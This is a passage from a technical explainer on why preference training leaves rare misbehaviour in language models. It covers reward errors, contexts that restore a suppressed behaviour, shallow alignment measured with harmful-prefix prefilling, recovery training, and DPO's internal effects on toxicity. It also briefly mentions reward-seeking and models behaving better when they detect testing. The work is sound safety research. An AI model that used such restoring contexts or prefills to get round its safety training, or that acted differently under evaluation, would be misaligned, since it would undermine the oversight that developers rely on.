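Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its responses to some prompt before reinforcement learning, misbehaving earns a reward 5 points lower than any other response, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of misbehaving by $e^{-5/0.5} = e^{-10}$, or about 1/22,000. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the new probability is about 4.6 in 10 million.

Now suppose a different context makes the odds a million times higher. The probability rises to about 31%.

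| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary context | 1% | 0.000046% |
| Context that multiplies the odds by a million | 99.99% | 31% |

Training still helps in the second context, where the starting model would almost always have misbehaved. But the 31% figure holds only if the full 5-point penalty applies there too. If the model learned to avoid the behaviour only in ordinary contexts, its probability in the second context could stay close to 99.99%.

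The KL penalty only slightly favours keeping the 460 cases. A model that never misbehaved, and was otherwise the same, would score about 0.0000002 points lower on the objective. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 would reduce the behaviour to about one in 48 billion responses, but a smaller $\beta$ also magnifies every other difference in reward, including those that come from the reward model's mistakes.

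Those mistakes can matter much more than the penalty. Suppose the reward model misses one in a hundred instances of the behaviour, perhaps because the wording is subtle, and gives them the same reward as a good response. The overall probability then settles at about 1 in 10,000, more than 200 times higher than it would be without the mistakes, and nearly all the remaining cases are ones the reward model misses. In this example, improving the reward model would help far more than reducing $\beta$.

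### Why the pressure fades

Training approaches the optimum step by step, and it pushes less hard on a behaviour as the behaviour becomes rarer. Let $p$ be the probability of misbehaving on a given prompt and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, which start at $z_0$. If misbehaving scores $\Delta$ points lower than anything else, the slope of the objective $J$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = -\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[\Delta + \beta\,(z - z_0)\big].$$

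The bracket reaches zero at the optimum, where the log-odds have fallen by $\Delta/\beta$. The factor in front of it, $p(1-p)$, is almost equal to $p$ when the behaviour is rare. In the worked example, the slope starts at about 0.05 and is at most 0.000005, about 10,000 times smaller, when the behaviour has fallen to one case in a million. If a model followed this slope with a fixed learning rate and no KL penalty, each halving of a rare behaviour's probability would take about twice as long as the one before.

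Training puts less pressure on a behaviour as it becomes rarer, because reinforcement learning works on responses that the model writes. One response to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts would contain about 310 cases of a behaviour with a 1% rate. At a rate of one in a million, there would be only a 3% chance of seeing any. An optimiser can enlarge small steps, but it can't penalise a response that never appears. The behaviour may still become rarer if training penalises similar responses, because both depend on many of the same weights.

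Other kinds of training have much the same limit. In supervised fine-tuning, if a model would give the demonstrated answer except for a probability $p$ of misbehaving, that probability adds only $-\ln(1-p)$ to the loss, which is about $p$ when $p$ is small. DPO can keep training on a rejected response that the model would no longer write, but the loss flattens once the model separates the two responses widely enough. The weakening training signal therefore limits preference training, but it is not a reason to prefer supervised fine-tuning.

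A developer can restore some of the training pressure against a behaviour by training on inputs that bring it out, but must know which inputs to use. Nam and colleagues did this by adding mistakes to the contexts of their DPO examples.

The slope above describes one behaviour on one prompt, but a real training run changes many traits at once, and they share weights. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team tested the framework across several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help explain why a bad trait has stopped declining. The reward may no longer penalise the trait, in which case the developer needs a better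 reward, or the trait may appear too rarely for the reward to have much effect, which calls for different training inputs.

Current probability also matters for behaviours that training rewards, because those that start out common get more reinforcement. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such effects as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. But a behaviour that starts out rare can still become common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to score well rather than just doing the task. There, reward-seeking could start at a lower probability and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough.

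Errors in the reward can do the same. If the reward model mistakenly scores a one-in-a-million behaviour 5 points above everything else, the formula raises the behaviour's probability to about 2.2% when $\beta$ is 0.5. A developer could easily miss the error, because a check of the reward model on typical responses would almost never include the behaviour. Dandapanthula and colleagues proved in a simplified setting that, if the labelled responses come from the starting model, correcting such errors takes more expert labels as the bad responses become rarer. They avoid this by labelling more of the unlikely responses that further optimisation could favour. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, this reduced the exploitation of reward errors, while labelling responses from the starting model did not.

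### Contexts that bring a behaviour back

Ordinary contexts can multiply the odds of a behaviour by a million. For example, a model will almost never answer an English question in Welsh, but a single line asking for Welsh can make a Welsh answer the most likely one.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that contexts that restore an unwanted behaviour must exist under certain assumptions. In their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, each sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some quality such as politeness. The average score of the sentences a model produces is its behaviour expectation. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

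$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+} .$$

The theorem has three parameters:

- $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read any context.
- $\beta$ measures how distinguishable the components are. In text from the ill-behaved component, each new sentence raises the logarithm of the ratio $P_{-}/P_{+}$ by more than this amount on average. The formulas below call it $d$, because $\beta$ already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.
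- $\gamma$ is a negative number. The ill-behaved component's average score never rises above it, whatever the context.

If $\alpha$ and $d$ are both positive, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a context after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The context need be no longer than

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

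sentences.

Bayes' rule explains why such contexts exist. After the model has read a context $s$, the odds of the ill-behaved component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)} .$$

The logarithm of the second fraction averages more than $nd$ over all $n$-sentence texts from that component. At least one of these texts must be at or above the average, so it multiplies the odds by more than $e^{nd}$. However small $\alpha$ is, such a text will outweigh it if $n$ is large enough, and the model will then behave almost exactly like the ill-behaved component.

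Making the behaviour rarer therefore raises the bound very slowly. Wolf and colleagues estimated $d$ at between 5 and 20 for Llama models on traits such as agreeableness, so cutting $\alpha$ by a factor of 1,000 would add at most one and a half sentences to the bound. Generating several responses and choosing the best-behaved one doesn't help much either, since with $k$ responses the bound rises by only $\ln(k)/d$.

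Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF might even make the behaviour easier to restore. In measurements of only two behaviours, they found that $d$ was about five times as large in a model trained with RLHF as in a pretrained one. If RLHF does raise $d$ that much, it would have to reduce a starting weight of 1% to less than one in ten billion to increase the bound.

### What the theorem assumes

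Describing a distribution as a mixture of a worse part and a better part is a weak assumption, because one can divide almost any distribution this way. The stronger assumptions are that the worse part stays bad after every possible context, and that each further sentence keeps distinguishing it from the better part.

The theorem guarantees that some context will restore a behaviour only if the behaviour has a positive probability and the model treats bad text as a sign that more bad text will follow. A model that produces one bad sentence in a billion, at random, whatever it has just read, meets only the first condition, and no context makes the behaviour more likely. The theorem requires a component that keeps misbehaving and holds a fixed share of the total probability. This model has no such component, because the probability of an unbroken run of bad sentences falls by a factor of a billion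 with each one.

Real models often treat it that way, as the experiments with planted mistakes show. But the effect varies widely between models, and training can reduce it. The theorem therefore gives developers a reason to train models to recover from bad contexts as well as to behave well in good ones.

Wolf and colleagues have only indirect evidence that real models contain separate well-behaved and ill-behaved components. Nobody can extract such components from a network, so they used separate models as stand-ins. Given a few bad sentences, Llama 2 13B chat shifted its output towards that of the ill-behaved stand-in about as quickly as the theory predicts. This is some support for the theory, but a model with no fixed ill-behaved component could respond in much the same way. The theorem also guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, so the model could still correct itself later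 in the response.

### Incomplete training and truncated sampling

In practice, preference training seldom reaches the optimum. Dandapanthula and colleagues call the reweighting formula a simplifying assumption. Korbak and colleagues note that a network may be unable to represent the best distribution exactly. They also say that their theory does not yet explain why the average reward in some RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

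Stopping training early usually leaves a behaviour more common than the formula predicts, but generalisation can make it rarer. A model that learns to avoid common insults may also avoid insults that never came up in training. The formula can't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately and takes the reward for every response as given. It describes the goal of training, while the network's behaviour in a new context depends on what it learned from its training examples.

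A simpler reason why probabilities stay above zero is that a language model computes a score for every possible next token and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so each token always has some chance. Even a model trained only on polite text would give every insult a positive probability. A positive probability alone therefore doesn't show that a behaviour survived preference training. The critics have to show that the behaviour is more likely, or easier to bring back, than in a comparable model that never had it.

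The probabilities users face can differ from those the model computes, because many systems use truncated sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before choosing one. Nucleus sampling with a 95% cutoff, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, then drops the rest. If misbehaviour in a given context has to start with a token with a one-in-a-million probability, the system will never misbehave there.

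However, a response can be unlikely even when each of its tokens is fairly likely. Six tokens in a row with a probability of 8.8% each have a combined probability of about 4.6 in 10 million, as in the worked example, but a 95% cutoff would never remove any of them. A false statement could easily consist of ordinary words in a plausible order. A different context can also lift a token above the cutoff, and Wolf and colleagues note that neither nucleus sampling nor always taking the most likely token avoids their result. Truncation leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs an open model can turn it off.

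### When a tiny probability is good enough

A behaviour's probability can be acceptable without being exactly zero. People accept small risks from aircraft and medicines, and the worked example's rate of 460 cases in a billion responses might be an excellent result. But developers can't easily confirm such a rate, and an average can hide large differences between inputs. A test with a million responses would miss the behaviour about 63% of the time, yet a service that gave a billion responses a day would produce it about 460 times daily.

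Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the behaviour. An average of 4.6 in 10 million could mean that every query has that same chance, or that one query in a million has a 46% chance and the rest have none. In the second case, anyone who sent one of those rare queries would have almost an even chance of seeing the behaviour, and could see it again by repeating the query.

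If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ independent queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^{n} .$$

If one query in 100,000 has more than a 10% chance of eliciting the behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including such a query, but a million queries from users will almost certainly include one.

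Developers can't measure $F$ directly with a small test, because the most dangerous queries are probably missing from it. Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can use a small test to forecast the largest probability among many more queries. Their forecasts covered behaviours such as helping users to make dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power, and held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, a developer would need to test about a million queries to forecast behaviour across a billion.

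*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success on a smaller scale. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, or 7,725 in total. Risk estimates from 30% of them reliably predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. This was a much easier test than forecasting for a set 1,000 times as large, because the 70% was little more than twice the size of the 30%.

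This research strengthens the case for accepting a small probability of a behaviour, because it lets developers forecast rare risks before release and fix some of them. But the forecasts assume that later queries will resemble the tested ones, and people who deliberately look for failures or find new uses for a model will send different queries. The forecasts could also be too low if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

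The acceptable probability of a behaviour depends on the harm it would do. A probability of 460 in a billion is probably fine for rude replies, but it may be too high for an agent that can delete a company's records. If such an agent takes 1,000 steps per task, and each step carries this risk independently, it will misbehave in about one task in 2,200. The steps are unlikely to be independent, because whatever the agent reads or writes early in a task stays in its context and can raise the odds of misbehaviour later.

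## Where in a response the training signal falls

The reweighting formula applies to whole responses, but a model writes one token at a time, so training can make a response rare by changing only a small part of it. If every harmful answer began with "Sure", a model that never began with "Sure" would never give one, even if its predictions for the rest of each answer were unchanged. Safety training often has roughly this effect, changing the first few tokens of a response much more than later ones. Researchers call this shallow alignment.

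### How chat models differ from base models

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from another model. At each position in an answer, they measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models' next-token probabilities. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once the opening of a harmful answer was in place, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model did.

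The Llama chat models began 96.1% of their refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat models began 96.7% of theirs with "I am unable". Starting a base model's answers with a refusal like these was enough to prevent most of the harmful ones. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 16.4% when the researchers began its answer with "I cannot", and to 2.1% when they began it with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B the figures were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who say they cannot do something seldom go on to do it, so training can make the model look safe by teaching it only the opening.

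Qi and colleagues explain why training takes this shortcut. In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations that open with a refusal, since nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then refuses. In RLHF, once nearly all of the model's responses open with a refusal, harmful openings are too rare to be penalised much.

### The harm horizon

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives how much training signal each position in a response receives. The objective is the same as in RLHF, except that training minimises a harm score between 0 and 1 for each complete response instead of maximising a reward.

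The derivation starts with a running forecast. After the model has written $t$ tokens, the expected harm is

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t\big],$$

averaged over all the ways the model might finish. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the average harm of the model's responses. After the last, the forecast equals the harm of the response it actually wrote. Each token changes the forecast by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$.

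These changes average zero, because the forecast already allows for everything the model might write next. It follows that changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the variance of harm splits exactly into one part per position:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Harm}) = \sum_t I_t, \qquad I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_t^2\big].$$

Young calls $I_t$ the harm information at position $t$.

The next step uses a standard result from reinforcement learning. The gradient of expected harm is the average of a response's harm multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. Both factors are sums over positions, so multiplying them out gives one term for every pair of positions. Most of these terms average to zero. A change in the forecast caused by an earlier token is already fixed when the model picks token $t$, and the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over the possible picks. A change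 caused by a later token averages zero whichever token the model picked at $t$. This leaves only the terms that pair a token with its own effect on the forecast:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

If every possible next token leaves the forecast unchanged, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of opening tokens that fully determines the harm score, so positions after it receive no signal from the harm term. If later tokens still slightly affect the score, their contribution is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, provided the model's sensitivity to its weights stays bounded.

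### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens. With the first, the model refuses (99%) or complies (1%). A refusal is always harmless. If the model complies, the second token makes the response harmful 90% of the time and harmless 10% of the time.

The average harm is $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$. The first token moves the forecast to 0 or to 0.9, and the second settles it at 0 or 1. The harm information is therefore

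$$I_1 = 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.0080, \qquad I_2 = 0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.0009.$$

The first token accounts for about 90% of the variance. The gradient is similarly uneven, since lowering the log-odds of complying reduces expected harm about ten times as fast as lowering the log-odds of harm after complying.

This imbalance grows during training. The second token matters only in responses that reach it, so its share of the signal shrinks as the model learns to refuse. If the model complied 90% of the time, as an untrained one might, the two slopes would be equal.

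Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation. That is true once the text so far determines how harmful the response will be. The reweighting formula leads to the same conclusion, because if every continuation earns the same reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ cancels and the trained model continues exactly as the starting model would.

In the example, though, the second token can still change the outcome. With the earlier penalty of 5 points and $\beta = 0.5$, the exact solution cuts the share of complying responses that are harmful from 90% to about 0.04%, so the best solution to the ordinary RLHF objective is far from shallow here. Training reaches this solution slowly because only one response in a hundred gets to the second token. Since every token keeps some probability, whether a response is harmful is exactly settled only when no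 possible continuation could change the verdict, for example because the response has already given away the dangerous detail.

### Limits of the derivation

The result about zero gradients holds for any network. Young also claims that later positions stay close to the base model, but this argument treats each position as if it had its own parameters. In a real network all positions share the same weights, so training aimed at the first token also changes the model's predictions for later ones. Young concedes this but proves that, past the horizon, such changes are uncorrelated with expected harm. This should reassure critics less than it might seem to, because expected harm is constant there and a constant is uncorrelated with everything. The shared weights might still make a model more likely to stop after it has begun a harmful response. Young predicts that they don't, and suggests testing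 this by measuring how often trained and base models recover from the same harmful text.

Young acknowledges that harm also depends on meaning. A model can commit to a harmful answer early and then word it in many ways, so a horizon counted in tokens may not match the point where the meaning becomes clear. In practice, the harm score also comes from a reward model, which may have its own horizon.

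Preference data make this last possibility plausible. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on only the opening part of each response. A reward model trained on full responses from one dataset picked the better answer 75.85% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test. One trained on the first 40% of each response scored 76.35%, and one trained on the first quarter scored 69.92%. The datasets covered general quality as well as safety. If someone asks whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, the first sentence usually shows which answer is better. Still, 40% of a long response is much more than a few tokens, and a good opening may only be a sign that the rest is good.

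### Other explanations for shallow alignment

Young's gradient formula describes training on a model's own responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning and DPO use fixed text. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shallow effects of training on fixed text to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has started. This is the pattern continuation described earlier, within a single response.

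In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score equals one minus its current probability. If a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99, but if it gives the next token after "I cannot" a probability of 98%, the push is only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is almost certain of each next token beyond some position, supervised fine-tuning or DPO with sufficiently small steps leaves its predictions at those later positions nearly unchanged.

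Lyu and colleagues' measurements support a weaker version of this claim. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions for both kinds of answer, but to around 0.5 rather than close to 1. They point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where several wordings would do. But at that level, their bound on how strongly the probabilities respond to training is no tighter than one that holds for any distribution, and the push from training is still half its maximum. Consistency can therefore explain why the signal weakens, but not why it would almost vanish.

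In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to a token's position itself. On Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependency and influence every later prediction, while the signal for later tokens decays. The claim about shorter chains is doubtful because in a transformer, the network design behind these models, the loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers.

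*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation and commits to a decision before it replies. The divergence caused by training spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. If position were the main cause, the divergence should have peaked at the beginning of the response. The later peak fits Young's account better than the gradient-decay account, although some of the divergence may come from teaching the model an unfamiliar format.

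### Training models to recover

An obvious remedy is to train on responses that have already turned harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues built 256 examples in which a refusal follows part of a harmful answer. The harmful part was empty in half of the training cases and 1 to 100 tokens long in the other half. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples together with ordinary requests, for which the target was the answer the model had given before fine-tuning.

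Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, and the retrained model did so 2.8% of the time. Given 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. After retraining, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five other benchmarks changed by no more than 1.3 points.

Lyu and colleagues found that training a model to recover from harmful openings carries over only partly to harmful text of other lengths or in other positions. They trained the same chat model on 50-token openings. It then failed to recover from 3.8% of 25-token openings and 20.9% of 100-token openings. When 25 harmful tokens appeared later in the response, it failed 18.4% of the time. Training on harmful text at varied positions reduced this last figure to 2.7%.

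Bach and colleagues penalised tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the aligned model did, while also training the model to imitate an exaggerated version of the aligned model. The rate of harmful continuations fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen-3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

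None of these methods used reinforcement learning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standard RLHF pipeline could also teach recovery. They trained two open reasoning models and rewarded only the final response. In one version, the models wrote all their own reasoning. In the other, called RECAP, some of the reasoning began with a flawed passage from another model. The passage led towards a harmful answer on harmful requests and a needless refusal on harmless ones, so the model had to change course to earn a high reward.

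The researchers then started each model on unsafe reasoning from a source they had not used in training, and measured how often the final response was safe:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved recovery by more than 30 points, even though the training included no planted bad starts. This doesn't refute Young's prediction, because a model can still give a safe response after reasoning badly, so the bad reasoning had not yet determined whether the response would be harmful. The 8B model had also given unsafe responses to about 42% of the requests without any planted reasoning, so it probably produced many bad starts of its own during training.

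RECAP did not make the models refuse more. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, the 8B model's helpfulness score was 90.4 before training, 78.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 91.9 after RECAP. When every harmful request in training came with flawed reasoning, the model did worse than when only some did, because it never learned to begin safely on its own. Supplying good reasoning was worse than supplying none, since the model could earn the reward just by continuing it.

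A fixed collection of bad starts may not resemble the mistakes a model makes later. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects bad starts during training. A separate guard model finds the point where the reasoning first turns unsafe, and the software saves the text up to that point and later restarts the model from it. New failures replace the oldest saved text, so the examples reflect the model's recent mistakes. The paper reports better robustness than earlier methods, especially on unfamiliar kinds of input.

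### Recovery penalties

Young proposes adding the missing signal to the objective directly. The new term charges the model, at every position in a set of harmful texts, for giving too little probability to recovery tokens such as "Sorry". Past the harm horizon this has an exact solution:

$$\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}} = e^{b}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability of a recovery token at that point, $p^{*}$ the probability after training, and $b$ the strength of the penalty. If $p_0$ is 1%, a penalty of 5 raises it to 60%. If $p_0$ is one in a million, even a 50% chance of recovery needs a penalty of about 13.8.

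Young warns that deeper alignment moves the model further from its base distribution and may reduce its fluency or knowledge somewhat. But the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the model's own responses, so changing what the model does after text it almost never writes adds very little to the penalty. Young shows in an appendix that the recovery penalty is effectively much stronger after such text.

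So far, only theory supports this objective. The objective also rewards the words that usually begin a recovery rather than recovery itself, so a model could write "Sorry" and then carry on. Young also notes that stopping halfway may sometimes be worse than finishing the answer and adding context.

### Any-Depth Alignment

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that reinserting the role marker for the assistant's turn partway through a harmful response often makes the model refuse. Their method does this at regular intervals while the model is writing. The software copies the response so far, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original response and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the response continues.

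A second version applies a linear probe to the model's internal state at the inserted marker and stops the response if the probe classifies the response as harmful. The researchers tested both versions on Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of harmful text, on four sets of requests. The unmodified model refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time, and a model with recovery training refused 47–61% of the time. Inserting the marker raised the rate to 79–94%, and using the probe raised it to nearly 100%. The probe wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of responses on any of eight benchmarks of harmless requests.

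The chat model's refusals therefore seem to depend more on the marker than on whether the model is at the start of a response. The model can still detect harmful text hundreds of tokens into a response, but it doesn't act on this when it continues writing. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so it works only while whoever runs the model keeps the checks switched on. Some harmful text may also reach the user before a check stops it.

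### Whether the objective is at fault

Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence that shallowness is not inherent to preference training. They kept the reward on the final response but changed where some of the model's attempts began, and recovery rose from about 80% to 98%. Young argues that developers need a different objective, not more data, but the two overlap here. A developer might think of the change as adding training examples, but it also changes the objective, because the reward is now averaged over attempts that begin badly as well as those that begin from nothing.

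Critics are therefore right that standard training does little to teach a model to recover once its response has gone wrong, but the remedies still do not remove the behaviour. Recovery training is less effective on cases further from its examples, and its effects can be fragile. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested how often a recovery-trained model refused after 100 tokens of harmful text, and found that 50 steps of ordinary instruction training cut the rate from 90% to 10%.

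Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusals, where the opening mostly determines the outcome. Sycophancy may be similar, since a reply that begins "You're right, I apologise" already concedes the point. But when a model invents someone's birthday in the middle of a biography, the error occurs at the date, so by Young's formula most of the training signal should fall there, however late it appears.

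## What preference training changes inside the network

Two models can avoid a behaviour equally often for different reasons. One may have lost the ability to produce it, while the other still has the components that produced it but rarely activates them. Outputs may not distinguish the two, so researchers compare models' internal states and weights before and after training. They often find that components linked to the old behaviour survive. Interpreting this finding is harder, partly because the methods provide weaker evidence than they appear to.

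### Probes, patching and weights

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the final version determines the probabilities for the next token.

Linear probes, the simple classifiers used in the work on role marks, test whether a concept is easy to read from the residual stream. A probe for toxicity learns to separate the vectors of toxic comments from those of harmless ones. Its weights define a direction, and the probe scores a new text by how far the text's vector points that way. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it writes. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that a transformer's internal states preserve all the information in its input. A powerful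 enough classifier could therefore recover any property of the text, however the model was trained.

Steering tests whether a direction in the model's activations affects behaviour. Researchers add or subtract a multiple of the direction in the residual stream while the model is writing. If this changes the output much more than a random direction of the same length does, the direction affects behaviour. However, a large multiple may produce text that the model would never write in ordinary use.

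Patching copies some of a tuned model's internal values into the base model. If the base model then behaves better, those values are enough to cause the improvement. But they depend on all the earlier layers, so training may have changed something in those layers instead. Patching can also create a combination of internal values that neither model would produce by itself.

Comparing weights is simple but can mislead. Researchers often use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of their length, and small changes in thousands of vectors can add up to a large change in output.

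### DPO and toxicity in GPT-2

The idea that preference training bypasses a behaviour owes much to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), in which Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, a small base model. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments, and it identified toxic ones with 94% accuracy. They then looked for the probe's direction in the model's weights.

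Each layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, and $v_i$ is a fixed vector that neuron $i$ adds to it. The vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the function $\sigma$ stays close to zero unless $k_i \cdot x$ is positive. If $v_i$ points towards swear words, activating the neuron makes them more likely. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ lay closest to the probe's direction, and the closest of these promoted insults and obscenities.

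On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the model's average score on an automatic toxicity measure was 0.453. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered the average to 0.245, so the direction did affect the output. DPO instead lowered it to 0.208, yet every set of weights, including the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original.

The toxic neurons had become less active because their input had changed. Small changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift of the residual stream away from the region where $k_i \cdot x$ is positive for those neurons. Lee and colleagues called this shift an offset and concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's toxic capability without removing it. They could restore the toxicity by editing the model directly. The published version also covers Llama 2 7B.

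The study's design may have favoured this result. The researchers made the toxic half of each preference pair by using their own probe to guide GPT-2 towards toxic text, so the training data emphasised the direction they later studied.

### A change spread across many neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, revised this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each pretrained model, they then set the activations of the 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction to their average values after DPO. If lower activations in toxic neurons explained the drop in toxicity, this should have reproduced most of it.

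| Model | Before DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four wider groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. Most of the rest came from small shifts throughout the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and Yang and colleagues divided these into four groups. Neurons that pointed towards toxicity had become less active, and those that pointed away from it had become more active. Patching all four groups reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model. In two models it exceeded DPO's effect, probably because the groups left out the neurons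 that contributed more to the toxic direction after training.

On this account, DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place but does much more than reduce their activity. Deleting those neurons would remove only part of what makes the text toxic.

*MetaSteer* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the idea of an offset, deriving that DPO's effect on an internal state is close to adding one fixed direction. The derivation assumes that the model responds linearly to small changes, and for a whole response it is exact only at the point where the preferred and rejected texts first differ.

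DPO can also leave parts of a model pushing against the preferred answer. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on 300 questions with passages that contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. The passage's answer was the preferred one. They switched off each of the 32 attention layers in turn and measured how much the model's preference for that answer changed. DPO reversed the average effect of eight layers, but 11 layers still pushed towards the other answer. In a larger test, the share of responses containing the passage's answer nevertheless rose from 59% to 89%.

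The opposing layers may be useful rather than left over from a fault. A model needs its learned facts when there is no passage to consult, so some layers may promote those facts whatever the context contains. DPO only had to make the model follow the passage over its learned facts more often.

### Evidence for a change in the middle layers

Chaudhury's patching study of Llama 3.2 1B, described earlier, suggests a more concentrated change. It used 80 preference pairs and measured how much patching raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. At one middle layer, four directions reproduced nearly all of the gain.

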